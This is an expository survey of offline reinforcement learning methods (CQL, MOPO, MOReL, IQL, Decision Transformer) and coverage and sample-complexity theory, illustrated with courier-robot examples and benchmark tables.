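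If the log were a hundred times larger with the same proportions and means, C would have 100 trips with a mean of 1.0, and its Hoeffding lower bound would be 0.864, the highest of the three. With a fixed α, the CQL penalties would not change, so CQL would still penalise actions that make up a small share of the log, even with plenty of examples of them. Kumar and colleagues note that the α needed for their guarantee shrinks as data accumulate, and they describe a variant that divides the penalty by the count.

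### The lower-bound theorem and the choice of α

The central theorem about CQL concerns the average Q-value over the actions that the policy takes in a state. For the simpler version of the loss,

estimated value ≤ true value − α · (accumulated penalty) + (accumulated sampling error)

where "accumulated" means summed over future steps with discounting. The penalty at each step is the policy's average of π/β − 1, which is zero if the policy copies the data and positive otherwise. If α is large enough for the second term to outweigh the third, the estimate is a lower bound on the policy's true value.

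This guarantee covers only the policy's average value in logged states, so the value of an individual action may still be too high. The proof also assumes that the behaviour policy gives every action some probability in each logged state, so it does not cover actions that policy would never take. The bound for the complete algorithm requires the policy to change slowly during training. Kumar and colleagues extended the main result from finite tables to linear functions and an idealised type of neural network, but left a rigorous analysis of ordinary deep networks to future work.

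"Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning" tests the lower bound on three datasets for the hopping robot. CQL's estimates were below the policy's true value by between 7 and 43. Without the term that pushes up the values of logged actions, they were too low by between 23 and 157. This extra pessimism made the learned policy worse. On data from a half-trained policy, removing the term reduced the return from 1,866 to 1,028.

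For the Atari games, Kumar and colleagues fixed α by hand. They used 1.0 with 10% of the available data and 4.0 with 1%, which fits the theory that smaller datasets need stronger penalties. For the robots, they set a threshold τ on the gap between the soft maximum and the average value of the logged actions. α rises while the gap exceeds τ and falls towards zero when the gap is smaller. On one of the mazes, a policy trained this way succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 21% for a fixed α of 5.

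Users still have to choose the threshold τ. With τ = 2, α sometimes rose into the millions and the Q-values fell to around minus one million. With τ = 10 on human demonstrations, the Q-values rose above one million in several cases. Kumar and colleagues chose 5 for the demonstrations and 10 for the walking robots by looking at the predicted values on the logged data. A hospital could make the same check without treating anyone. But the check only detects estimates that have diverged, and both 5 and 10 looked stable on the walking tasks. Kumar and colleagues chose the actor's learning rate by how well the resulting policies performed, and they trained for a fixed million steps because they had no offline measure of when to stop.

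### Penalties from several critics

Another substitute for the count is disagreement. An engineer can train several critics on the same log from different random starting points. If they agree where data are plentiful and differ elsewhere, either of these can serve as a lower bound:

lowest of Q₁(s, a), …, Qₙ(s, a)

mean of the Qᵢ(s, a) − λ · (their standard deviation)

Suppose ten critics have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The lowest of the ten estimates will be 1.54 too low on average, which counteracts the upward bias from choosing the action with the highest value. Now suppose all ten also share an error of +3, perhaps because networks of the same design extrapolate in the same direction from the same data. The spread between the estimates does not change, so the learner cannot tell this case from the first, but the lowest estimate is now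 1.46 too high on average.

In *CARE-VI*, Zou, Shi and colleagues (2026) describe the same limitation in online learning, where disagreement between two critics can't reveal an error they share. They add a fixed minimum to the uncertainty estimate and check it against noise of known size. An offline learner has no comparable check for unseen actions, because it would need to know what those actions lead to.

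In the CQL experiments, taking the minimum of several critics did not prevent large overestimates. On the hopping robot's medium-expert data, the minimum of two critics exceeded the policy's true value by 3.7 million, and the minimum of twenty exceeded it by 24,000. Adding critics did not always reduce the error. On the medium data, it rose from 438 million with four critics to 1.1 trillion with ten. BEAR, which also constrains the policy, overestimated by only 66 on the medium-expert data and 4 on the medium data.

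These results are for ensembles used without any other safeguard. Ensembles are still used in combination with other methods, as in ReBRAC-v2, which combines four critics with a constraint on the actor.

### MOPO: practising in a simulator with an uncertainty penalty

Model-based methods use the log to train a simulator, a network that predicts the next state and reward from the current state and action. The policy then practises in the simulator, where its mistakes hurt nobody. Without further safeguards, it will learn to exploit the simulator's errors. For example, if the simulator wrongly predicts that the robot can drive across the canal, the policy will learn to take that shortcut.

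Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from every simulated reward:

penalised reward = r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a)

The term u(s, a) estimates how wrong the simulator is about action a in state s. The method trains several such networks, simulates short trajectories from logged states and penalises the rewards along them. It then trains an ordinary actor-critic learner on a mixture of real and simulated transitions. The policy may go beyond the logged data if the expected gain exceeds the penalty.

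If u is never smaller than the simulator's true error, and λ is large enough, the penalised return in the simulator is a lower bound on the real return. The learned policy π̂ then satisfies

return of π̂ ≥ return of π − 2λ · (expected sum of u along π's simulated path)

for every policy π. Since the simulator should be fairly accurate along paths the couriers took, π̂ should do about as well as they did or better.

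Both conditions are hard to meet in practice. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the theoretical value of λ is 99 if u measures the error in the predicted probabilities. An error of one percentage point would then subtract 0.99 from the reward, nearly the most the robot can earn in a step. Yu and colleagues instead let the user choose λ. For u, they use the largest standard deviation that any of the networks predicts for its own output, an estimate that they say has no theoretical guarantee of being large enough.

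MOPO's penalty can be too large or too small. If the log contains a thousand crossings of the frozen canal and the ice broke on half of them, an accurate simulator predicts a wide spread of outcomes, and MOPO penalises the crossing although its risks are well known. If no courier ever swerved on the bridge, all the networks may predict the result of swerving with a small standard deviation and be wrong, and MOPO will hardly penalise it. According to *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024), Yu and colleagues tried only this measure of uncertainty, and later researchers tested others.

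The benefit of practising in a learned simulator is clearest when the task changes. Yu and colleagues replaced the rewards in a simulated running robot's training records with new ones for jumping as well as running. The best episode in the data scored 1,809 under the new rewards. MOPO reached 4,017, and the same method without the penalty reached 2,971. BEAR, which stays close to logged behaviour, scored only 17. MOPO's policy had to reach states that were not in the data, and it first tried to do so outside its learned simulator when the researchers tested it, which on a real robot would have been a live experiment.

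### MOReL: halting where the simulator is unreliable

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) replaces the gradual penalty with a cutoff. It trains four simulators and treats a state and action as unknown if the largest distance between any two of their predictions for the next state exceeds a threshold. An unknown action sends the policy to an artificial state called HALT, which it can never leave and where it receives a reward of −κ at every step. With κ = 10 and γ = 0.9, a single unknown action adds −90 to the return. A planning algorithm then looks for the best policy in this modified simulator.

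MOPO lets a policy take a few uncertain steps through a region the data doesn't cover if the predicted return beyond it is high enough. MOReL prevents this, at least if κ is large.

Kidambi and colleagues proved a limit on how much a policy's return in the modified simulator can exceed its real return. The limit is the sum of a term for errors about where trips start and 2γRα/(1 − γ)², where R is the largest reward in absolute terms and α is now the simulator's largest error in the known region. With γ = 0.99, R = 1 and an error of only 0.01, the second term is 198. Every possible return lies between −100 and 100, so the guarantee may be useless for realistic errors.

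The experiments were more encouraging. For the four walking robots, the return in the modified simulator followed the real return closely and never exceeded it by much. A version without the HALT state learned useful policies at first, but on three of the robots its performance could collapse after a few hundred rounds of improvement. However, the theorem assumes that the simulator is accurate wherever the detector outputs "known", whereas the practical detector only checks that four networks agree. If all four make the same wrong prediction, the detector will output "known" and the policy will rely on that prediction.

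Later methods have kept both designs. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts MOPO's penalty to a different training algorithm for use on real robots. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends a simulated trip when it enters unknown territory and gives zero reward from then on. This is pessimistic only if continuing the trip would be worth more than zero. A delivery robot that loses points for every stretch of road might score higher by being halted than by finishing a long trip.

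### Benchmark results from 2020 and the position now

In 2020 these methods were a large improvement over earlier ones. CQL was the only method in its comparison to score above zero on the two largest mazes, with 15.8 and 14.9. On data that mixed random and expert behaviour for the two-legged walker, it scored 91.1, while the best earlier method scored 2.7. However, behaviour cloning did better on one of the pen-turning datasets for the robotic hand, scoring 56.9 against 40.3 for the better of two CQL versions.

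Kidambi and colleagues compared published D4RL scores for the three walking robots. The table averages them by the kind of data.

| Data | BEAR | CQL | MOPO | MOReL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 14.6 | 17.7 | 19.9 | 38.8 |
| Medium | 51.0 | 68.5 | 29.4 | 71.8 |
| Medium-replay | 30.5 | 42.5 | 53.2 | 61.2 |
| Medium-expert | 63.3 | 90.7 | 43.9 | 85.9 |
| All twelve datasets | 39.8 | 54.9 | 36.6 | 64.4 |

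Small differences in this table mean little. For BEAR on the hopping robot's medium-expert data, the CQL and MOPO papers give a score of 4.0 and the MOReL paper gives 96.3, although all three cite the D4RL paper as their source.

MOPO scored poorly on medium-expert data, half of which come from an expert. For the hopping robot, it scored 23.7, while plain cloning scored 111.9. MOPO without its penalty averaged 56.0, though with wide variation between runs. Yu and colleagues suspected that data with little variety in the actions, such as the medium datasets, make it hard to learn a simulator that generalises. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026), a later study of cancer treatment schedules, notes that MOPO often fails to match expert performance even when the dataset contains it.

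CQL now serves mainly as a baseline and as a component of newer methods. In *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Oh (2026) keep its penalty but replace the one-step backup with an average over many steps of each logged trip. Their λ, which is unrelated to MOPO's, draws the estimates towards the value of a mixture of the behaviour policy, with weight λ, and the learned policy, with weight 1 − λ. These estimates are less prone to runaway growth, so a mild penalty is enough. They found that their method consistently beat existing one-step methods on D4RL. ReBRAC-v2, the leader on OGBench, doesn't use a CQL-style penalty.

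### Setting the strength of the penalty

In the three-route example, the strength of the pessimism hardly matters, since the margins come from counts and the learner picks B at any confidence level up to 99.9999%. The α in CQL, the λ in MOPO and the threshold in MOReL have no such natural scale. Kim and Oh cite several studies that found CQL's performance highly sensitive to α, and they list tolerance of different values among the main advantages of their own method.

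One response is to let the data set the penalty. Zhou and colleagues, whose method of asking an expert came up earlier, also replaced CQL's single α with one for each action:

α(s, a) = (1 − M(s, a)) · α₀

M(s, a) is a network's confidence, scored from 0 to 1, that the action belongs to the dataset. An action with a score of 0.9 gets a tenth of the full penalty. An automatic penalty like this depends on a good uncertainty estimate, but during training most scores were high, so the penalties were too weak and did little to separate familiar actions from unfamiliar ones. Zhou and colleagues fixed this with a steeper formula, which adds another parameter for the user to set.

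A user also can't find the right strength of pessimism by choosing the setting with the highest pessimistic value, because weaker pessimism gives higher values. Lowering λ in MOPO raises the simulated return of every policy that has incurred a penalty. Loosening the threshold in MOReL has a similar effect, since fewer actions lead to HALT. Training policies at several strengths and trying each in the real world would mean running some that were trained with penalties that were too weak.

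## Implicit Q-learning and other methods that never evaluate unseen actions

Pessimistic methods evaluate unseen actions and then lower the estimates, and the user must decide by how much. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) introduced implicit Q-learning (IQL), which trains the critic only on actions that are in the log. IQL never estimates the values of unseen actions during training, so the user has no penalty to set.

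### Expectiles

The easiest way to keep unseen actions out of the Bellman backup is to replace the maximum over next actions with the value of the action the courier took next. This gives the value of the behaviour policy, which averages over the courier's good and bad choices, but the learner needs the value of the best choice in the log.

IQL gets closer to the best choice with an expectile, a lopsided average. The ordinary average of a set of numbers is the value m that minimises the sum of squared differences from m. An expectile gives those squared differences unequal weights, τ for numbers above m and 1 − τ for numbers below it:

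L(u) = τu² if u ≥ 0, and (1 − τ)u² if u < 0

Suppose a good action worth 1 makes up 10% of the logged actions at a junction, and the other actions are worth 0. The expectile is the m at which the two sides balance:

τ × 0.1 × (1 − m) = (1 − τ) × 0.9 × m

With τ = 0.5 this is the ordinary average, 0.1. With τ = 0.9 it is 0.5, and with τ = 0.99 it is 0.92. It never exceeds 1, the value of the best logged action.

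### The three losses of IQL

IQL trains a state value V, a critic Q and a policy π, each with its own loss. Every average below is over logged transitions:

1. State value: E[L(Q(s, a) − V(s))]
2. Critic: E[(r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a))²]
3. Policy: −E[exp(β(Q(s, a) − V(s))) · log π(a | s)]

The first loss fits V(s) to an upper expectile of the Q-values of the logged actions. The second trains Q with a Bellman backup that uses V(s′) in place of the maximum over next actions. Since s′ is a logged state and V was fitted to logged actions, no step requires the Q-value of an action outside the log. With continuous states, the log rarely holds two actions for the same state, so the network takes its expectile across similar states. The first two losses don't use the policy, so its mistakes cannot affect the learned values.

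A single loss could replace the first two by fitting Q(s, a) to an upper expectile of the whole backup target. Kostrikov and colleagues rejected this because it overvalues actions that occasionally have lucky outcomes. Suppose that every courier on the bank crosses the frozen canal, and that one crossing in ten earns 1 while the rest earn 0. An expectile of 0.9 over these outcomes values the crossing at 0.5, although its average outcome is 0.1. IQL first averages the outcomes into a Q-value of 0.1 and only then takes an expectile over actions. Some variants for goal-reaching tasks drop the critic and score an action by V(s′) − V(s). *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) notes that this brings the bias back, because the action is credited for a lucky transition.

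If V is fitted exactly, V(s) never exceeds the value of the best action that the behaviour policy might take, and it approaches that value as τ approaches 1. A higher τ makes the optimisation harder. Kostrikov and colleagues used 0.7 for the walking robots and 0.9 for the mazes.

The choice of τ matters most on long tasks. A task might have five junctions in a row, with 10% good actions at each and a reward of 1 for getting all five right. Without discounting, the best policy's value at the first junction is 1. Plain averaging multiplies the value by 0.1 at every junction, which gives an estimate of 0.00001. Setting τ to 0.9 gives 0.03, and setting it to 0.99 gives 0.65. Kostrikov and colleagues saw this effect in a small U-shaped maze, using data from one optimal trip and 99 random ones. The averaged values shrank toward zero long before they reached the start, whereas IQL with τ = 0.95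 came close to the true values.

On nine D4RL walking datasets, IQL had a mean score of 76.9, about the same as CQL (77.6) and a method that averages over logged actions (76.1). On six maze datasets, most of which require stitching, the mean scores were 63.0 for IQL, 50.6 for CQL and 20.9 for the method that averages over logged actions.

### Advantage-weighted imitation

The third loss is weighted behaviour cloning. The difference Q(s, a) − V(s), called the advantage, measures how much better an action is than the state's expectile value. With β = 0, every logged action counts equally, which is plain cloning. A larger β gives more weight to actions with high advantages.

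In the earlier example, routes A, B and C to the hospital have 900, 90 and 1 logged trips and mean rewards of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. With τ = 0.9 and β = 10, the extracted policy would take A on 56% of its trips, B on 41% and C on 3%. With β = 30, it would take C on 81% of its trips, although the log contains only one trip on that route. Kostrikov and colleagues cap each weight at 100, which at β = 30 would reduce C's share to 5% and raise B's to 93%. IQL makes no allowance for scarce data, so even though it avoids unseen actions, it can still rely too heavily on an action that the log contains only once.

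The finished policy can also produce actions that are not in the log. IQL's policy predicts one average action with some spread, so it can steer into the bollard as a simple cloned policy can. In a state unlike any in the log, the network has to generalise, and nothing keeps its output close to a sensible action.

In *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Shan and colleagues (2026) measured how often trained policies chose actions outside a region meant to hold 95% of a cloned policy's actions. The cloned policy did so 6.8% of the time, a policy trained to maximise Q-values with a cloning penalty 16.8%, and an advantage-weighted policy 31.3%. The advantage-weighted policy was trained jointly with its critic, unlike IQL's, so its figure may not apply to IQL. The result still shows that a policy trained by weighted imitation of logged actions can choose actions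 well away from them.

### Policy extraction as the bottleneck

Most research on offline learning had aimed at better value estimates. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, tested whether results depended more on the values or on policy extraction, the step that turns values into a policy. In 15,488 training runs across eight environments, they varied the amount of data for the critic and for the policy separately. They compared advantage-weighted imitation with two other ways of extracting a policy. One picks the highest-valued of several cloned candidates, much as BCQ does. The other follows the gradient of the critic, with a cloning term like the one in TD3+BC:

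maximise E[Q(s, π(s)) + α log π(a | s)]

The gradient method matched or beat advantage-weighted imitation in 15 of 16 settings. With the same kind of IQL critic and data from exploratory policies, a simulated walker scored 99 using weighted imitation, 140 using the best of several candidate actions and 191 using the gradient method. The policy extraction method often mattered more than the value learning method, though not in a large maze with sparse rewards.

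Park and colleagues give three reasons why weighted imitation is weak. The policy's actions stay within the range spanned by the logged ones, so it cannot choose an action just outside that range even when the critic rates it higher. A few examples can also dominate training and make the policy overfit, since an example with a weight of e¹⁰ counts about 3,000 times as much as one with a weight of e². Finally, every weight is positive, so a large enough network can memorise the whole log, including the bad actions, and end up doing plain cloning.

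The better-scoring gradient method loses part of IQL's appeal because it evaluates the policy's own action, which the log may not contain. The damage is limited because the critic is already trained, so an overestimate cannot spread through further backups. But, as with TD3+BC, a large enough overestimate can still outweigh the cloning term.

Later experiments confirm that extraction matters, but the best method varies between them. *Flow Q-Learning* (Park, Li and Levine, 2025) trained a cloned policy that turns noise into an action over many small steps, then trained a second policy to produce the action in one step while also raising the Q-value. This method averaged 43.8 on fifty OGBench tasks, while a version that differed only in using advantage-weighted extraction averaged 16.0.

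Lin and colleagues instead trained the policy without the critic, by cloning the logged behaviour. At each step they drew several candidate actions from it and executed the one with the highest Q-value. The table gives success rates in per cent on OGBench tasks in which the policy has to reach a given goal.

| Method | Humanoid maze | Two cubes | Puzzle | All 30 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 7 | 6 | 1 | 14 |
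| Policy trained with an IQL critic | 19 | 67 | 28 | 48 |
| Cloned candidates, IQL critic | 50 | 79 | 84 | 68 |
| Cloned candidates, plain Q-learning critic | 33 | 61 | 87 | 61 |

Even a plain Q-learning critic was useful when it only had to rank plausible actions. It did slightly better than IQL's critic on the puzzle, and Lin and colleagues suspect that the expectile weakens the signal from rare good actions over a long task, as in the five-junction example. With the IQL critic on the two-cube task, success rose from 5% with one candidate action to 77% with four, then fell to 62% with 32, probably because a larger sample is more likely to include an unusual action whose value the critic overestimates. The method also cannot choose a good action that the cloned policy never proposes.

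Park and colleagues found another bottleneck that no extraction method removes. They trained IQL policies offline on six tasks, continued training them live, and compared their actions with an expert's. In many of the tasks, the policies improved only in the states they reached when acting, while their accuracy on logged states stayed flat. Apparently, they had already learned about as much as they could from offline training in familiar states, and were limited by errors in unfamiliar states, which a policy first encounters at deployment. Data covering more states helped, even when its actions were noisier.

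### Decision Transformer

It is possible to avoid evaluating unseen actions by not estimating values at all. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, trained a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to predict the next action in a logged trip. Each trip becomes a sequence:

R₁, s₁, a₁, R₂, s₂, a₂, …, where Rₜ = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r at the end of the trip

Rₜ is the return-to-go, the total reward still to come. During training it is known because the trip is over. When the policy acts, the user supplies a target instead. If a robot starts with a target of 10 and loses 3 points on the main road, its target becomes 13. The model outputs the action that usually went with similar returns in similar states.

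Chen and colleagues reported that the model averaged 74.7 on nine D4RL walking datasets, against 63.9 for CQL. Kostrikov and colleagues pointed out that the CQL scores came from an older version of the datasets, and that CQL averaged 77.6 on the version used for the model. Cloning the best 10% of trips gave 74.0, so on these tasks the model may do little more than find and imitate the good trips. On the six maze datasets, the model averaged 18.7 against IQL's 63.0, and it never reached the goal on the four larger ones. If no courier in the log went from the depot to the hospital, no logged sequence has the high return the user asks for.

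According to *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026), users generally set the first target above the highest theoretically possible return, to prompt better behaviour. No log can contain a trip with such a return, so although the model no longer has to extrapolate the value of an action, it has to extrapolate what someone who achieved that return would have done.

### Mistaking luck for skill

A high return can come from good decisions or good luck, and a return-conditioned model cannot distinguish the two. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) demonstrates this with a one-step gamble. A safe action always gives a reward of 1. A risky action gives 1 half the time and −6 otherwise, for an average of −2.5. A third action also gives a random reward, but never exactly 1. All three actions appear equally often in the log.

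Now set the target to 1. Of the logged trips that earned 1, two thirds took the safe action and one third took the risky one and won. The model copies those proportions, and its average return is

⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × (−2.5) = −0.17

The losing gambles have a different return, so they don't affect what the model does when the target is 1. With more data, the model would only reproduce the same proportions more exactly. A Q-value averages the wins with the losses, so a value-based method can learn to avoid the gamble. In the experiment, CQL earned 1.0, while a Decision Transformer with the best target earned −0.02.

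On harder games the comparison was mixed. In a simplified version of the sliding puzzle 2048, where new tiles appear at random, the Decision Transformer scored 0.57 and CQL 0.70. At Connect Four, against an opponent that sometimes fails to block the rightmost column, the Decision Transformer did better, scoring 0.80 to CQL's 0.61. Driving and conversation involve chance, but Paster and colleagues note that the usual benchmarks, the walking robots and Atari games, are deterministic or nearly so, which hides the problem.

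They also proved that a model of this kind can reliably achieve a target only if knowing the target reveals nothing about how chance events turned out. Their remedy, ESPER, sorts trips into groups so that knowing a trip's group does not help predict the next state. It then replaces each trip's return with its group's average. Winning and losing gambles fall into the same group, so the target becomes an expected return. ESPER scored 1.0 on the gamble, 0.99 at Connect Four and 0.81 on 2048, but it depends on a fairly accurate model of the environment.

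### What each family can improve on

Return-conditioned models can improve on the average trip if the log contains whole trips that went well for repeatable reasons. IQL can also combine the good parts of different trips. Because it averages over outcomes, it can learn that a risky action is bad if the log contains enough examples of that action failing. IQL's value estimates are limited to what the logged actions can achieve. Methods that constrain the policy but still evaluate its actions, such as ReBRAC, can choose actions slightly different from those in the log.

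The families rank differently on different tasks. ReBRAC has a higher OGBench average than IQL, and in the *Flow Q-Learning* experiments it scored 26 to IQL's 4 on the largest maze for a four-legged robot. On a medium-sized maze for a humanoid, however, IQL scored 33 to ReBRAC's 22. For pessimistic methods, it can be possible to guarantee a minimum level of performance. Kim and Oh prove that the mixture policy their method learns does at least as well as the behaviour policy, apart from sampling error.

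A high score also does not show that a policy keeps to its data. Lin and colleagues varied the penalty α in CQL on the two-cube task and recorded success and the share of actions outside the cloned policy's usual region. That share was lowest at α = 2, but success peaked at α = 10. Tuning α for success alone would therefore have selected a policy that left the region more often than the policy trained at α = 2.

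## How much of the environment the data must cover

The guarantee for pessimistic value iteration is only useful if the log covers the path of a good policy. The usual measure of this is the concentrability coefficient, the largest ratio between how often a policy visits a state and action and how often the log contains them:

K(π) = the largest value of d(s, a) / μ(s, a) over all states and actions

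Here μ(s, a) is the fraction of logged transitions with the state-action pair (s, a), and d(s, a) is the fraction of steps at which policy π visits that pair, with later steps discounted.

Suppose that turning onto the canal path at a certain junction makes up 20% of the best policy's steps but only 1% of the log. The ratio is 20, and K is also 20 if no other state-action pair has a higher ratio. A log of 10,000 transitions would contain about 100 examples of the turn, while the best policy would have produced about 2,000 in the same number of steps. The couriers' log would have to be 20 times as large to contain 2,000. K would be infinite if the log had no examples of the turn, and 1 if the best policy had produced the log.

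For a single decision, K is just 1 divided by the action's share of the log. In the earlier log of 900, 90 and 1 trips on three routes to the hospital, K is 1.1 for route A, 11 for B and 991 for C. An action with coefficient K appears about N/K times in a log of N trips, so its Hoeffding margin is

margin = √(K · ln(2/δ) / 2N)

Doubling K therefore doubles the number of trips needed for the same margin.

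### All-policy and single-policy coverage

Older analyses of fitted Q-iteration required all-policy coverage, meaning that K had to be small for every policy the learner might produce. Jiang and Xie show where this requirement comes from. Let π* be the best policy and π̂ the one that always takes the action with the highest learned Q-value. Then

value of π* − value of π̂ ≤ (average of [backup − Q] over π*'s visits + average of [Q − backup] over π̂'s visits) / (1 − γ)

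where "backup" means the exact Bellman backup of Q, without sampling error. Training makes the difference between Q and its backup small on the log. It is also small on π*'s visits if K(π*) is small, and on π̂'s visits if K(π̂) is small. But π̂ depends on whatever errors the learner happens to make, so nobody knows in advance where it will go. The older analyses dealt with this by assuming coverage of every possible policy.

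All-policy coverage is often impractical. In a town where every route passes through ten junctions with four exits each, and routes never rejoin after they split, there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 routes. However the couriers divide their trips, at least one route gets no more than 1/1,048,576 of them, so the policy that always takes that route has a K of at least 1,048,576. Jiang and Xie note that the requirement is milder in environments with a simple hidden structure. Even there, someone has to collect data on everything a policy might do, including steering into the canal, so all-policy coverage would move the exploration risk to whoever gathers the data.

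Pessimistic methods need only single-policy coverage, which means a small K for one good policy. The proof is short for a single decision. Let R(a) be the true mean reward of action a and L(a) its lower bound. The learner picks the action â with the highest lower bound, while the best action is a*. If all the bounds hold,

R(a*) − R(â) ≤ R(a*) − L(â) ≤ R(a*) − L(a*)

The first step holds because R(â) is at least L(â), and the second because L(â) is at least L(a*). The loss is therefore at most the difference between the true value of a* and its lower bound, which is at most twice the margin of a*. This bound does not depend on the margins of the other actions.

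For longer tasks, the argument uses the two averages in the inequality above. The second average, divided by 1 − γ, equals the amount by which the Q-values overestimate the return of π̂. With pessimistic Q-values this amount is zero or negative, so it can be dropped. Only errors along π*'s path remain, and a small K(π*) is enough to control them. The log can therefore consist entirely of sensible driving and needs no examples of falling into the canal.

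A learner needs pessimism even when the data cover the best policy well. Suppose that 455 of 500 logged trips took the main road, which always earns 0.5, and that the other 45 each took a different side street. Every side street earns 1 on a quarter of days and 0 otherwise. The main road is the best choice, and its K is only 1.1. But the chance that none of the 45 side-street trips earned 1 is about 1 in 420,000, so a learner that picks the road with the highest mean in the data will almost certainly choose a side street and earn 0.25 on average.

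*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) proved that for any log size of 500 samples or more, there is a problem with K no higher than 1.1 in which choosing the action with the highest observed mean reward loses nearly 0.3 on average. Choosing the action with the highest lower bound instead gives a loss that shrinks roughly as 1/√N, where N is the number of samples.

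### How many transitions are enough

For tasks with S states and rewards between 0 and 1, Rashidinejad and colleagues showed that pessimistic value iteration comes within ε of the best return with about

N = S · K(π*) / ((1 − γ)⁵ · ε²)

transitions, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Li, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the power of 1/(1 − γ) from 5 to 3. They also proved a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can manage with substantially fewer transitions in the worst case.

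With 1,000 states, γ = 0.9 and K = 20, returns lie between 0 and 10. For a policy within 0.5 of the best return, the first formula gives 8 billion transitions and the second gives 80 million. With γ = 0.99, the two formulas differ by a factor of 10,000.

Li and colleagues got this improvement by using a Bernstein-style margin. Hoeffding's margin depends only on the number of examples and the range of possible values, while theirs is also smaller where the value of the next state varies little. Some earlier algorithms had reached the best possible rate, but only with very large logs. One of them needed more than about H⁹ · S · K samples for a task with H steps, which is 20 trillion for a ten-step task with the same S and K. Li and colleagues' result holds for any target accuracy.

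Less data is enough when the log comes almost entirely from an expert. Rashidinejad and colleagues found that when K is very close to 1, the loss falls as 1/N instead of 1/√N, so quadrupling the data cuts the loss to a quarter instead of a half.

For a single decision, imitation can do even better. If the best action makes up more than half of the log, the expected loss from choosing the most common action shrinks exponentially with N. But if the best action makes up less than half, this rule can fail however large the log is. In the three-route log, it picks A even if B is best. No single penalty strength makes the lower-bound rule optimal in both cases, and a user rarely knows which case applies. But when there are at least two states with one decision in each, the lower-bound rule is optimal for every K, up to logarithmic factors.

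### Realizability and Bellman completeness

These formulas don't help with a robot that sees camera images, because the number of possible states is enormous. The learner has to generalise by choosing its Q-function from a limited class, such as the functions a certain network can represent. The guarantees then depend on assumptions about that class, such as realizability (it contains the true value function) and Bellman completeness (it contains the Bellman backup of each of its members).

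In ordinary prediction, it is enough to have sufficient data and a function class that contains the true function, a condition called realizability. These are not enough for fitted Q-iteration, because each round fits the Bellman backup of the previous round's function, and the class may contain no function close to that target.

An example with two places and one action in each shows how this can go wrong. Driving along a street earns 0 and leads to a square, where delivering the parcel earns 1 and ends the trip. If γ is 0.9 and we write each function as (value of the street, value of the square), the true values are (0.9, 1). A class that contains only this function is complete, because applying the Bellman backup to the function returns the same function.

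Suppose the class also includes the function (9, 10). Its backup is (9, 1), because the street's value becomes 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the square's becomes 1. The class still contains the true values, but it is no longer complete because it doesn't contain (9, 1).

Suppose the learner starts from (9, 10) and the log has twice as many transitions from the street as from the square. The target is then (9, 1). The weighted squared error is 1 × 9² = 81 for (9, 10) and 2 × 8.1² ≈ 131 for the true function, so the learner picks (9, 10) in every round, and more data of the same kind won't change its choice. Adding (9, 1) to the class makes it complete again, and the learner reaches the true values in two rounds.

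Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, points out that enlarging a function class always preserves realizability but can destroy completeness. Engineers normally respond to poor predictions by trying a larger network, but in offline reinforcement learning this might make matters worse. Jiang and Xie also recall a 1996 result that fitted Q-iteration can diverge even with unlimited data and a one-parameter class that contains the true function.

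If the class does meet the conditions, pessimism again reduces the coverage requirement to a single policy. Jiang and Xie describe a method that considers, for each candidate policy, every Q-function in the class that is consistent with the log. It scores the policy by the lowest return that any of these functions predicts, then picks the policy with the highest score. With n logged transitions, its loss is at most about

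V / (1 − γ) · √(K(π*) · ln(M/δ) / n)

where V is the largest possible return and M is the number of Q-functions in the class times the number of candidate policies. The number of states no longer appears. The class must contain the true Q-function of every candidate policy, but it has to be complete only for the policy used as the comparison.

This method is usually impractical because it has to search over all policies and Q-functions. An efficient version exists for Q-functions that are linear in known features. Jiang and Xie note that adaptations for deep networks lose the guarantee.

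Linear features can also make coverage easier to achieve. If a street's value depends linearly on its length and traffic, a log with enough variety in both can help estimate the value of a street that no courier has used. K would be infinite for a policy that takes that street, but a version of the coefficient based on features could still be small. The guarantee then depends on the linear model being right.

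The results so far assume that the log records a reward at every step, but a hospital may record only whether the patient recovered. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) studies logs with one label per trip, equal on average to the trip's total reward. Under realizability and completeness, its pessimistic method needs about H⁴ · K(π*) / ε² trips. This is about H times as many as with a reward at every step, or 10 times as many for a ten-step task. The paper proves that this dependence on H is unavoidable. If a trip counts as a success only when every step succeeds, the number of trips needed can grow as 2^H even when K is small.

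### Single-policy coverage with realizability

Before 2022, every guarantee made a strong assumption about either the data, such as all-policy coverage, or the function class, such as completeness. Zhan, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability*, found an algorithm that needs neither. Instead of evaluating many policies, it directly estimates how often the best policy visits each state and action, by solving

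maximise (average reward over d) − α · (average of f(d/μ) over the log)

subject to a constraint that visits to each state match arrivals there. The function f makes it costly for d to differ from μ. The algorithm uses two function classes, one for the ratio d/μ and one for a value function that enforces the constraint. Each class has to contain only one particular function, the solution to this problem.

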